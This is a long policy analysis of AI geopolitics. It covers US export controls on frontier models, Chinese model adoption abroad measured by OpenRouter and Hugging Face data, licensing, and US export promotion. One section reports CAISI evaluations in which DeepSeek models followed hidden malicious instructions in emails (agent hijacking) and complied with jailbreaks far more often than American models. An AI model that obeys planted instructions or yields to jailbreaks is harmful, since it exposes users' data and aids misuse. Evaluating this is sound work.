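According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

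Mayer Brown considers it new for Commerce to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. Commerce also treated answering a request over the internet as an export, contrary to the long-standing advice of its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on remote access. It relied on a provision about countries such as China and Russia to require licences for foreigners everywhere.

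The order's worldwide scope seems the hardest part to justify with the stated reason. Commerce could argue that a narrower order would be easy to evade because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian, but the same argument would support a worldwide ban on almost any product sold online. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

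The legal doubts may matter less to companies than how quickly BIS can use these letters. Kessler told Congress that the letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary system. A developer that expects to lose a product within hours has a strong reason to cooperate beforehand, even if it thinks it would eventually win in court.

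### The reaction abroad

G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that the US government recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called its response "strictly nationalist". According to the National Law Review, he also warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. He promised more money for French AI.

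The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

Washington did not use the cut-off to demand anything from France or any other ally, so the case is weak evidence that the United States would use AI to coerce its friends. It is much better evidence that allies can lose access because of a dispute that has nothing to do with them. The practical damage was limited because few hospitals or banks can have built essential systems on models that were only three days old.

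### American companies' bans on Chinese customers

Developers also refuse customers when no government has ordered them to. OpenAI has blocked access to its API from China since July 2024, and Anthropic bans majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that Beijing's internet controls also block American AI services. The bans therefore cost the companies few sales in China that Beijing would have allowed. A ban based on ownership has more effect on a Chinese-owned business in Singapore, which could otherwise open an account like any other local firm.

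A ban based on ownership stops honest customers more reliably than those who hide who they are. A laboratory that wants to distil an American model (train its own model on the American model's answers) can buy access through other people's accounts or create false identities.

OpenAI complained to a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were doing this, according to testimony by Mahmood. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts. It told Fox News that the Chinese laboratories' gains were "substantial", though it could not measure them precisely. OpenAI and Anthropic can see their own traffic better than anyone else can, but they also benefit if the US government acts against their competitors.

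The US government has since supported the accusation. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an advisory that named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) says the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. An advisory helps companies recognise suspicious accounts but doesn't give them a new way to punish the people behind them.

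The Commerce Department could go further and use the reasoning in its June letter to require companies to get a licence before serving suspected distillers. Tech Policy Press points out that export controls were built around separate transfers, whereas anyone can query an online model at any time. A licence requirement would work against customers that use their real names, but enforcing it against fake accounts would depend on identity checks that companies already struggle to make.

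Washington has a clearer legal response to the theft of internal files than to distillation. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted in January of stealing AI trade secrets, though his conviction was partially overturned in August. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him. Distillation requires no stolen files, because it trains a new model on the original model's answers.

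### What can the developer of an open-weight model still withhold?

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, around the time Fable went offline. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model.

Z.AI can't switch off downloaded copies, but it could stop publishing new versions, repairing faults or helping customers install the model. Other developers keep some control through licences, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3's commercial terms. A developer can sue a company that breaks the licence, but the company's copy of the model keeps working.

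How much an update matters depends on the job. A hospital could use the same model to summarise records for years if its staff were satisfied with the results. A bank that uses AI to find weaknesses in its network would soon need a newer model, because attackers would have one. The bank could also pay someone else to train its copy further, which is impossible with a closed model whose developer has withdrawn it.

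A company that controls a model's updates can also make changes its customers do not want. Anthropic's additional safeguards applied to every Fable customer, whereas a user who runs an open-weight model can test a new version first and keep the old one if the old one works better. A customer that rents an open-weight model from a host can keep using the old version only if the host still offers it.

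### TikTok and China's controls on algorithms

China can stop a company from selling an algorithm abroad. In August 2020, weeks after Trump first ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed a licence to transfer the algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users, so Beijing could block any sale that included it. A buyer without the algorithm would have had to build another.

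A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban. It also barred cooperation with ByteDance on operating the recommendation algorithm. In September 2025, after talks in Madrid, a Chinese official said the two governments had agreed on a framework that included licensing the algorithm. Later that month, Trump approved a plan and declared that it satisfied the law.

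The TikTok deal closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture took over American users' data, the algorithm and content moderation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, each own 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. According to its founding announcement, the venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle hosts the algorithm in its US cloud. ByteDance's side of the business kept advertising and online shopping.

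ByteDance supplied TikTok's original algorithm, the joint venture trains the American version, and Oracle runs the machines. ByteDance can't switch off the American version if the venture and Oracle control the only working copy. It may be able to withhold later improvements or enforce the terms of its licence, but it is unclear from public descriptions of the deal how far those rights go. The US government has authority over both the venture and Oracle, so it now has more power than Beijing to interrupt the service.

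China's export rule was probably one reason ByteDance licensed TikTok's algorithm instead of selling it outright, but ByteDance also had its own reasons to keep an algorithm it uses in other countries. Beijing could influence the terms on which the algorithm left China, but it did not stop the United States from gaining control over TikTok's American operation.

Beijing has since intervened in a sale of AI technology that had already left China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent developer that had started in China and moved to Singapore. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In April China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Moving a company's headquarters abroad may therefore not be enough for Chinese founders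 to escape Chinese control.

China also decides which AI services its own public may use. Each public-facing service must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By the end of 2025 more than 700 large models had completed the process, according to Lawfare.

### American restrictions on Chinese models and apps

The United States has no general review of this kind, so it has mostly restricted Chinese AI through government purchasing. Federal contracting rules already kept TikTok off the devices of agencies and their contractors. Inside Global Tech (2025) reported that Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. Congress later barred DeepSeek from intelligence systems through the defence act for 2026.

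The broadest order so far covers federal civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security issued it on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, and must remove both from their systems. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many contractors must also check whether they or their subcontractors used such products in their government work. They have three business days to report any use they find.

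DHS based the order on the grounds that DeepSeek stores data in China, that it could pass on what federal employees type, and that researchers had found serious flaws in its iPhone app. These are good reasons to keep employees off DeepSeek's own service, but weaker reasons to ban a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American machines, because such a product need not send DeepSeek anything. A downloaded model could still write insecure code or give slanted answers, but an agency could test for those problems without banning every product built on the model.

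China's commerce ministry said the order harmed Chinese firms and ignored understandings between Trump and President Xi Jinping, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The ministry called on Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue instead.

Private American companies may still use Chinese models. In July officials were considering security warnings and tighter purchasing rules to discourage this use without banning it, according to an Axios report summarized in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List the year before. That list mainly restricts what companies send to the listed firm, so it is poorly suited to stopping Americans from downloading a model the firm has published.

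The Commerce Department has a more suitable power over foreign technology supply chains. Under rules that grew out of a 2019 executive order, it can prohibit transactions involving information technology from China and other countries it calls foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, banning new sales to American customers and, later, updates to existing copies. The software stayed on computers but, without updates, became less useful as new viruses appeared.

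A similar order against DeepSeek could force American hosts to stop offering its models and software companies to remove them from their products. It would be much harder to enforce against a company that had quietly installed the weights on its own servers. That company would also lose less than Kaspersky's customers did, because a language model can keep summarising letters without the daily updates that antivirus software needs.

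## How have Chinese models spread abroad?

Software developers in many countries now use Chinese AI models, and Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had around half the market in Belarus and Cuba in 2025. But nobody has measured the Chinese share of all AI use outside China. A widely repeated figure of 61% seems to come from data on the ten most popular models on a single service in one week of February 2026.

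### Where the 61% comes from

That service is OpenRouter, which gives developers access to several hundred models through one account. It sends each request to the model the customer chose and counts the tokens in both the request and the answer. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*, a Russian-language news article, reports that OpenRouter's ten most popular models processed 8.7 trillion tokens in a week in late February. The Chinese models among them processed 5.3 trillion, or 61%. The whole platform processed 12.1 trillion tokens, so those Chinese models had about 44% of the total. Chinese models outside the top ten would add to that share.

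The National Law Review later reported that Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of all OpenRouter tokens in mid-2026. This may be the February figure without its qualification, although the Chinese share had probably risen by then.

Other percentages from OpenRouter measure different things. *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of all tokens in the year to November 2025 (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). *The ATOM Report* compared only the leading open-weight models, leaving out Claude and most of OpenAI's models, and found a Chinese share of 72.7% in January 2026 (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

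Journalists have focused on American companies. Quartz (2026) reports that these companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from early February, peaking at 46%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 60% for July.

The most recent numbers, from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), cover the week ending 22 November. Six of OpenRouter's nine most popular models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion. Yicai doesn't break down the remaining 80 trillion by country.

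| Period | What the percentage compares | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Year to November 2025 | Chinese open-weight models with all models | 13% |
| January 2026 | Chinese models with other leading open-weight models | 72.7% |
| Late February 2026 | Chinese models with others in the top ten | 61% |
| Late February 2026 | Chinese models in the top ten with all models | 44% |
| July 2026 | Chinese models with all models, American companies only | About 60% |
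| Week to 22 November 2026 | Six leading Chinese models with all models | 53% |

### Why OpenRouter's customers are not typical

A company that has settled on ChatGPT or Claude usually buys it from the developer or a large cloud company, so OpenRouter has no record of its use. OpenRouter's data also leave out consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. The service is most useful to developers who want to compare models or switch between them, and these developers probably care more about price than the average business does.

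The customers also use models for unusual work. In the study by Aubakirova and colleagues, more than half of open-weight model use was for role-play and storytelling. Over 80% of all tokens were in English. About 5% were in simplified Chinese, so some customers may be in China, and their use would not count as spread abroad.

Counting tokens also favours cheap models. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of customers' spending, which means its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else. A model that needs more tokens for the same job also gets a larger share, and Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* says Kimi K3 uses far more tokens than its American rivals.

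A few heavy users could greatly affect the totals. One DeepSeek model processed 31% of all OpenRouter tokens in the November week. The platform's weekly total had grown 29-fold in a year, probably more because of automated agents working through long tasks than because of new customers. The data are good evidence that developers who can easily choose between models often choose Chinese ones, but they aren't evidence of what hospitals, banks or ordinary chatbot users choose.

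### Downloads and adapted models

Developers publish most open-weight models on the website Hugging Face, which counts downloads. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023. By March 2026, developers had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for more than four-fifths of the Chinese total.

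Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company whose software tests fetch a small model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a cloud company that downloads Kimi once and serves it to a million customers may add only one. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run and which programmers often load in automated tests. The totals also group models by where the developer is headquartered, not where the downloads took place, so they include some downloads in China.

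Derivative models are better evidence that people are working with Chinese technology. A derivative is a model made by training an existing one further, for example on legal documents or a regional language. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives on Hugging Face had a Chinese base, compared with 10% in November 2023. Lambert and Brand counted a derivative only if it named its base model and had more than five downloads. That threshold is low, so many of these models may have hardly any users. But some are important. The National Law Review reports that the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and a version of Singapore's SEA-LION are both built on Qwen.

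The available measures all show a shift from American to Chinese open-weight models, as Lambert and Brand argue, but they give different results for individual companies. Qwen dominates downloads, while DeepSeek gets far more use on OpenRouter. In January 2026, a month after releasing its MiMo-V2-Flash model, Xiaomi had 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter but no comparable share of downloads.

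### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft has published estimates of DeepSeek's market share in 2025:

| Country | DeepSeek's market share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |

Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Use was low in North America and Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea, where people already had other services that suited them.

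These estimates come from the same kind of platform data as Microsoft's AI user share, so they are also less reliable where many people go online only by phone. They probably also miss DeepSeek models that other companies offer under their own names. Microsoft sells competing AI services, but that gives it no obvious reason to misstate DeepSeek's share in Cuba.

A large share of a small market can mean few users. If 10% of a country's working-age people use AI and half of them choose DeepSeek, only 5% of working-age people use it. The estimates also predate the models that Chinese companies released in 2026, so they may be out of date.

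### Companies that use Chinese models

Reports about individual companies are easier to check but often don't show how much those companies use Chinese models. Pinterest has confirmed that it uses them to improve recommendations and shopping features, according to Digital Watch's *China gains ground in global AI race*. Bloomberg reported that DoorDash and Airbnb had adopted Chinese models because they were cheaper, and Cheng (2026) also names Siemens as an adopter in *China's cheap AI flood*. But Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, told CNBC that its AI activity runs mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited".

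Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimates that about 80% of start-ups using open-source AI work with Chinese models, according to ITC.ua. The estimate excludes start-ups that use only closed models, and it is one investor's impression, not a survey result.

### Why have Chinese models spread?

Price is the most common explanation for the spread of Chinese models abroad. According to Quartz, an OpenRouter analyst said that Chinese open-weight models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. The gap can be larger. In February, MiniMax charged $0.30 for a million input tokens and $1.10 for a million output tokens for its M2.5 model, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $0.52 with M2.5 and $10 with Claude. If M2.5 had used three times as many tokens, the job would still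 have cost $1.56.

But price doesn't explain much by itself. Across the models on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This understates the effect of price if better models cost more, since their quality attracts customers who would otherwise be put off by the price. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* quotes an analyst who points out that DeepSeek raised its prices for its latest flagship models in August and still led the ranking in October. DeepSeek may still have been cheap after the increase, but customers evidently found its models good enough to keep using.

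For many jobs, a cheaper model doesn't have to match the best one. In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Eugene Cheah, the head of an AI company, compares the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda. The AI assistant company Lindy is among the start-ups that have switched to Chinese models.

Weaker competition from American open models also helped Chinese models spread. In January 2025, Meta's Llama had 37.4% of open-model use on OpenRouter. By August, after the release of Llama 4, its share among the leading open models had fallen to zero. Lambert and Brand find that the best Chinese open-weight models have outperformed the best American ones since December 2024. They argue that even a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because developers who want an open-weight model tend to pick the best one. This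 explains the speed of the change better than price does, since Llama was also free.

Free weights matter most to customers who want to keep data on their own machines or adapt a model. Qwen has an advantage with these customers because Alibaba releases it in many sizes, while DeepSeek concentrates on a few very large models. A developer in Singapore can test an idea on a small version of Qwen and later use a larger one.

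Limits on American services are probably the main reason for DeepSeek's high shares in Russia, Belarus and Cuba. People who can't open an account with an American company have to choose among the remaining services, and DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card. Chinese models were already gaining users on OpenRouter in February, so the trend can't have started with the June order that took Anthropic's Fable offline. But the order did give companies elsewhere a reason to worry about losing access too.

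Microsoft partly credits DeepSeek's growth in Africa to Huawei and other Chinese companies, which have promoted it through partnerships and telecom services. Its account relies partly on a Bloomberg report from October 2025. The explanation is plausible, but free access could have produced much of the same growth. A better test would compare African countries where Huawei promoted DeepSeek with similar countries where it did not.

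### Chinese models on American chips

Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Bresnick argue that the United States is helping Chinese models spread. American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, and China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. Chinese models can still reach those customers because anyone with American chips can run them.

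The American companies Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks all serve Chinese models on American chips, and Nvidia publishes material to help developers run them. At least 16 providers outside China offer a recent DeepSeek model. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick conclude that success in exporting chips and cloud services can undermine another American goal, getting the world to use American models. They think wider use of Chinese models adds to China's soft power and earns money for its laboratories.

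Dean Ball, the main staff author of President Trump's order on exporting American AI, has warned that the United States could subsidise data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*.

The evidence for this channel is strong, but its benefit to China depends on the model's licence. If Baseten serves a model under a licence that requires no payment, the customer's money goes to Baseten and its suppliers. The Chinese developer may gain reputation but earns nothing directly. The American host also keeps the customer relationship and can suspend the service, so the United States loses less than if the same customer bought from Alibaba's cloud.

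If Washington banned American hosts from serving these models, a customer in Brazil could move to a non-American host with Nvidia chips, and the United States would lose both the hosting revenue and its direct influence over the service. The ban would slow the spread of Chinese models more if they were too large for most other hosts to run. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, may be an example.

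### How a developer earns from free weights

Chinese developers make money most directly by running their own models and charging for access. But anyone else can run a model with a permissive licence and keep the revenue. Developers also have to buy or rent enough chips to serve their customers. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Moonshot responded with a licence that makes other hosts pay. Under the licence terms published by Moonshot AI, anyone may download, change and use K3 free of charge, with two main restrictions:

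- A company that sells access to AI models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any 12 months.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither restriction applies to internal use. A hospital could run K3 on its own machines to summarise records for its doctors without paying Moonshot. A software company could build K3 into one feature of its product without a separate agreement, because the licence requires one only when customers get meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. Amazon would need such an agreement to offer K3 in its catalogue of models.

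Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported in August that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed on how to split revenue, who could see what data or how to check token counts. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies, according to Reuters' sources.

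Few customers can afford to run a model as large as K3 themselves, which gives Moonshot some bargaining power. But if Moonshot asks too much, a host can offer another open-weight model instead. Alibaba is also seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open model, and it has experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud.

Wide use has not yet made these companies reliably profitable. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* explains that low fees in China can make losses grow with the number of users. Wei Shen, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, calls an open model a "powerful distribution strategy" but not a complete business model. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May and is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, so investors are still funding part of the expansion. If they become less willing to do so,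 Chinese developers may raise prices or publish fewer of their best models.

### Does foreign use give Beijing control?

Much of the apparent success of Chinese models on OpenRouter comes from use on American hosts. Such use gives Beijing little direct control, as when the health ministry ran Qwen in an Amazon data centre. Beijing has more power over people who use DeepSeek's own chatbot, so Microsoft's estimates for Belarus and Cuba may be more relevant to Chinese power than OpenRouter's larger token counts.

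The K3 licence gives Beijing another possible means of control. If Beijing told Moonshot to end its agreements with American hosts, those hosts would have to stop selling K3 or risk a lawsuit. A hospital running its own copy would be unaffected. Moonshot could also learn about customers if the agreements required hosts to share detailed usage records. Data access was one of the issues still open in the August talks.

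The same agreements give Washington more influence over Moonshot. According to Webster and Xu, former Biden administration official Peter Harrell thinks courts might treat a plain download as a transfer of information, which the government may not be able to prohibit. A contract with a Chinese company is much easier to regulate. The government could ban the transaction or put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might add the company to a trade blacklist. US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and illegally acquiring Nvidia chips. The company denies that distillation explains K3's performance.

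Beijing could also restrict future releases. A national project like SEA-LION would then fall behind or have to move its work to another model. Beijing does not seem to have decided how to use this power. Herald Business describes officials who want Chinese companies to compete with American ones but also to keep the strategic and economic benefits in China.

### CAISI's tests for security and bias

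A Chinese model can also cause problems for users without any instruction from Beijing, if it is easy to misuse or gives slanted answers. CAISI examined both risks in autumn 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's online service, so the results reflect the models themselves, not DeepSeek's handling of data.

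One test measured agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, such as a line in an email telling it to send out the user's passwords. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions, according to iHLS.

Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. DeepSeek complied with 94% of harmful requests and the American models with 8%, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

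To test for political bias, CAISI asked DeepSeek and American models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese. DeepSeek gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and measured how often its answers matched Communist Party talking points. According to NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, they matched about 26% of the time in Chinese, 7% in English and very rarely in Spanish and Arabic. This difference suggests that Moonshot was mainly trying to satisfy China's domestic rules, since a campaign to influence foreigners would presumably have included Spanish and Arabic.

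These tests have several weaknesses. The political test covered only Chinese government narratives, so it can't show whether American models have biases of their own. The hijacking result is a ratio, and 12 times a very small risk may still be small. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models that it could not download, and their developers may have added protections that raw weights lack. Companies that run DeepSeek can add their own filters, although many probably won't.

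CAISI's cost comparison is less convincing than its security tests. It found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* points out that this result depended on comparing DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller American model, and that CAISI acknowledged the comparison's limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on cost in CAISI's 2026 results.

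The Commerce Department also presented the results in a partisan way. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. This framing is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests, but it doesn't explain away a difference as large as 94% against 8%.

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks but did not refuse to help with them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had turned off the safeguards around the closed American models to measure what those models could do at full ability, so the results don't show how often the public versions would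 have refused.

Semafor points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, along with any propaganda the Chinese government requires. Political bias is therefore a smaller problem for a company with good engineers than for a school that uses the model unmodified. But attackers can also remove any protections the developer included, which makes the public less safe.

### What the Chinese state promises and delivers

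The Chinese government also promotes AI abroad through diplomacy. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, an AI capacity-building plan in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. China presents itself as supporting developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. It offers AI training to people from developing countries. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

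Wong and Fedasiuk think this diplomacy could help Chinese companies by shaping other countries' rules. If another government copied China's rules on registering AI services and controlling their political content, Chinese companies would already know how to comply, while American companies would face new costs and awkward political choices. This prediction is reasonable, but endorsing a Chinese initiative at the United Nations doesn't commit a government to copying China's rules or buying its models.

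Announcements are much easier to find than results. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that Chinese engagement may have been "more performative than substantive", though they expect it to improve China's reputation anyway. A training programme can introduce officials to Chinese products, but attendance figures don't show what their ministries later buy. The proposed organisation would have to offer members something useful, such as computing power or technical help, to have much effect on AI use.

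The Digital Silk Road, the technology part of China's Belt and Road investment programme, has a more practical connection to AI because models need networks and data centres. Chinese companies already operate data centres in several African and South Asian countries. But people on a Chinese-built network don't have to use a Chinese model, and a data centre built for storage may have no AI chips. Huawei's promotion of DeepSeek is a clearer example of how Chinese models reach users abroad, though it is partly ordinary business rather than entirely the state's work.

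China's shortage of advanced chips limits what these programmes can offer. Beijing can promise a foreign government training, network equipment and free models, but it can't supply large numbers of AI chips without taking them from Chinese companies that need them. A country that accepts a Chinese model will therefore often run it on American chips or use a service hosted in someone else's data centre. This could change if Huawei's production grows faster than demand in China.

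### American open-weight models

American companies can compete by publishing good open-weight models. Together, Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI, IBM and other newer American entrants had about 56 million downloads from August 2025 to March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen had 154 million in February alone. But small models account for most of Qwen's lead, and some larger American models have done very well.

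To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. A score of 1 means the two have equal downloads. Six months after release, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored about 11 after two months. Z.AI's GLM-5 reached 20 after one month but fell to 7 after three. By May 2026, developers had downloaded GPT-OSS 120B 37.8 million times, about six times as often as any other model in its size class. Developers were evidently willing to use American open-weight models when suitable ones were available.

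Downloads don't show that American models are replacing Chinese ones in finished products. In the week to 22 November 2026, the three American models in OpenRouter's top nine together had about a sixth of the volume of the six Chinese ones. An American alternative has to be good enough for the job, and companies have to keep improving it, as Llama's collapse shows.

Amazon entered this market with Ergo in December 2026. Raschka estimates that it is less capable than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so developers who want the most capable open-weight model will still choose Kimi. Ergo may appeal more to American government contractors and other customers who can't or don't want to use Chinese models. It is too new to have useful adoption figures.

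Amazon and Nvidia have a commercial reason to keep releasing open-weight models even if they earn nothing from the models themselves, because people who run them need to rent computing power or buy chips. OpenAI has a weaker incentive, since a very good free model could take customers from its paid ones. None of these companies can keep Chinese laboratories from downloading the models too, so the more advanced the models are, the more useful they will be to Chinese competitors as well as to customers abroad.

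## How does the United States promote its AI abroad?

The US government's main programme for selling AI abroad is the American SI Exports Program, formerly the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department selects groups of companies that can together supply everything a foreign buyer needs, from chips to applications, and then helps them find customers. It named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. As of early December, neither Commerce nor the companies appeared to have announced a signed sale of a selected package, so it is too early to tell whether the programme wins customers that American companies would otherwise have lost.

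### What a package must contain

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in Executive Order 14320, which he signed on 23 July 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme, and the department launched it on the final day, 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies could not apply until April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as delayed and sometimes confusing.

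Commerce accepts two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers a complete package and doesn't need a buyer when it applies. The package must cover the five layers listed in Commerce's call for pre-set proposals in the Federal Register (2026). An "on-demand" consortium forms around one foreign deal and supplies only the layers that the deal requires.

| Layer | What it includes | Main condition |
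|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | At least 51% American content by value |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | No supplier from a "country of concern" |
| Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner is at least 51% American |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | No supplier from a "country of concern" |
| Applications | Software for uses such as health care or farming | No supplier from a "country of concern" |

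The hardware test is the more flexible of the two 51% tests. It measures how much of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts and assembly. Suppose a package contains $60 million of chips made in Taiwan and $40 million of equipment made in Texas. Its American content would be about 40%, even if an American company sold the chips. Commerce could ask for changes, or select the package anyway if it judged that doing so was in the national interest.

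The model test has an exception for open-weight models. An American company can meet the ownership condition by deploying, adapting and supporting an open-weight model that someone else developed, so a package could include one from France. It could not include Qwen, because Commerce refuses any package with an open-weight model from a developer in a country of concern, a legal category that includes China.

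A foreign company may also be the main hardware supplier or provide the model in exceptional cases, but only in a package for its own country. Commerce calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". A Korean model developer could have this role in a package for South Korea but not in one for Brazil.

Companies based in China or with majority Chinese ownership can't be members, subcontractors or local partners. But applicants have to disclose any hardware from such companies, which suggests that Commerce is prepared to accept some of it. A complete ban would be hard to meet, given China's position in batteries and network equipment.

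### What selected groups receive

Selection puts a package on a "menu" that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign governments and companies. A buyer can choose the whole package or only some of its layers. The group may also receive:

- introductions to foreign officials and government support in bidding for particular deals
- priority when Commerce reviews its export licence applications
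- priority referrals to federal lenders

None of this is guaranteed. The Commerce Department can still refuse a licence, a lender can reject the loan, and the government can support a competing American bid.

Industry groups submitted 78 applications before the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, which would have meant September for most groups that applied late in the window, but it took about two months longer.

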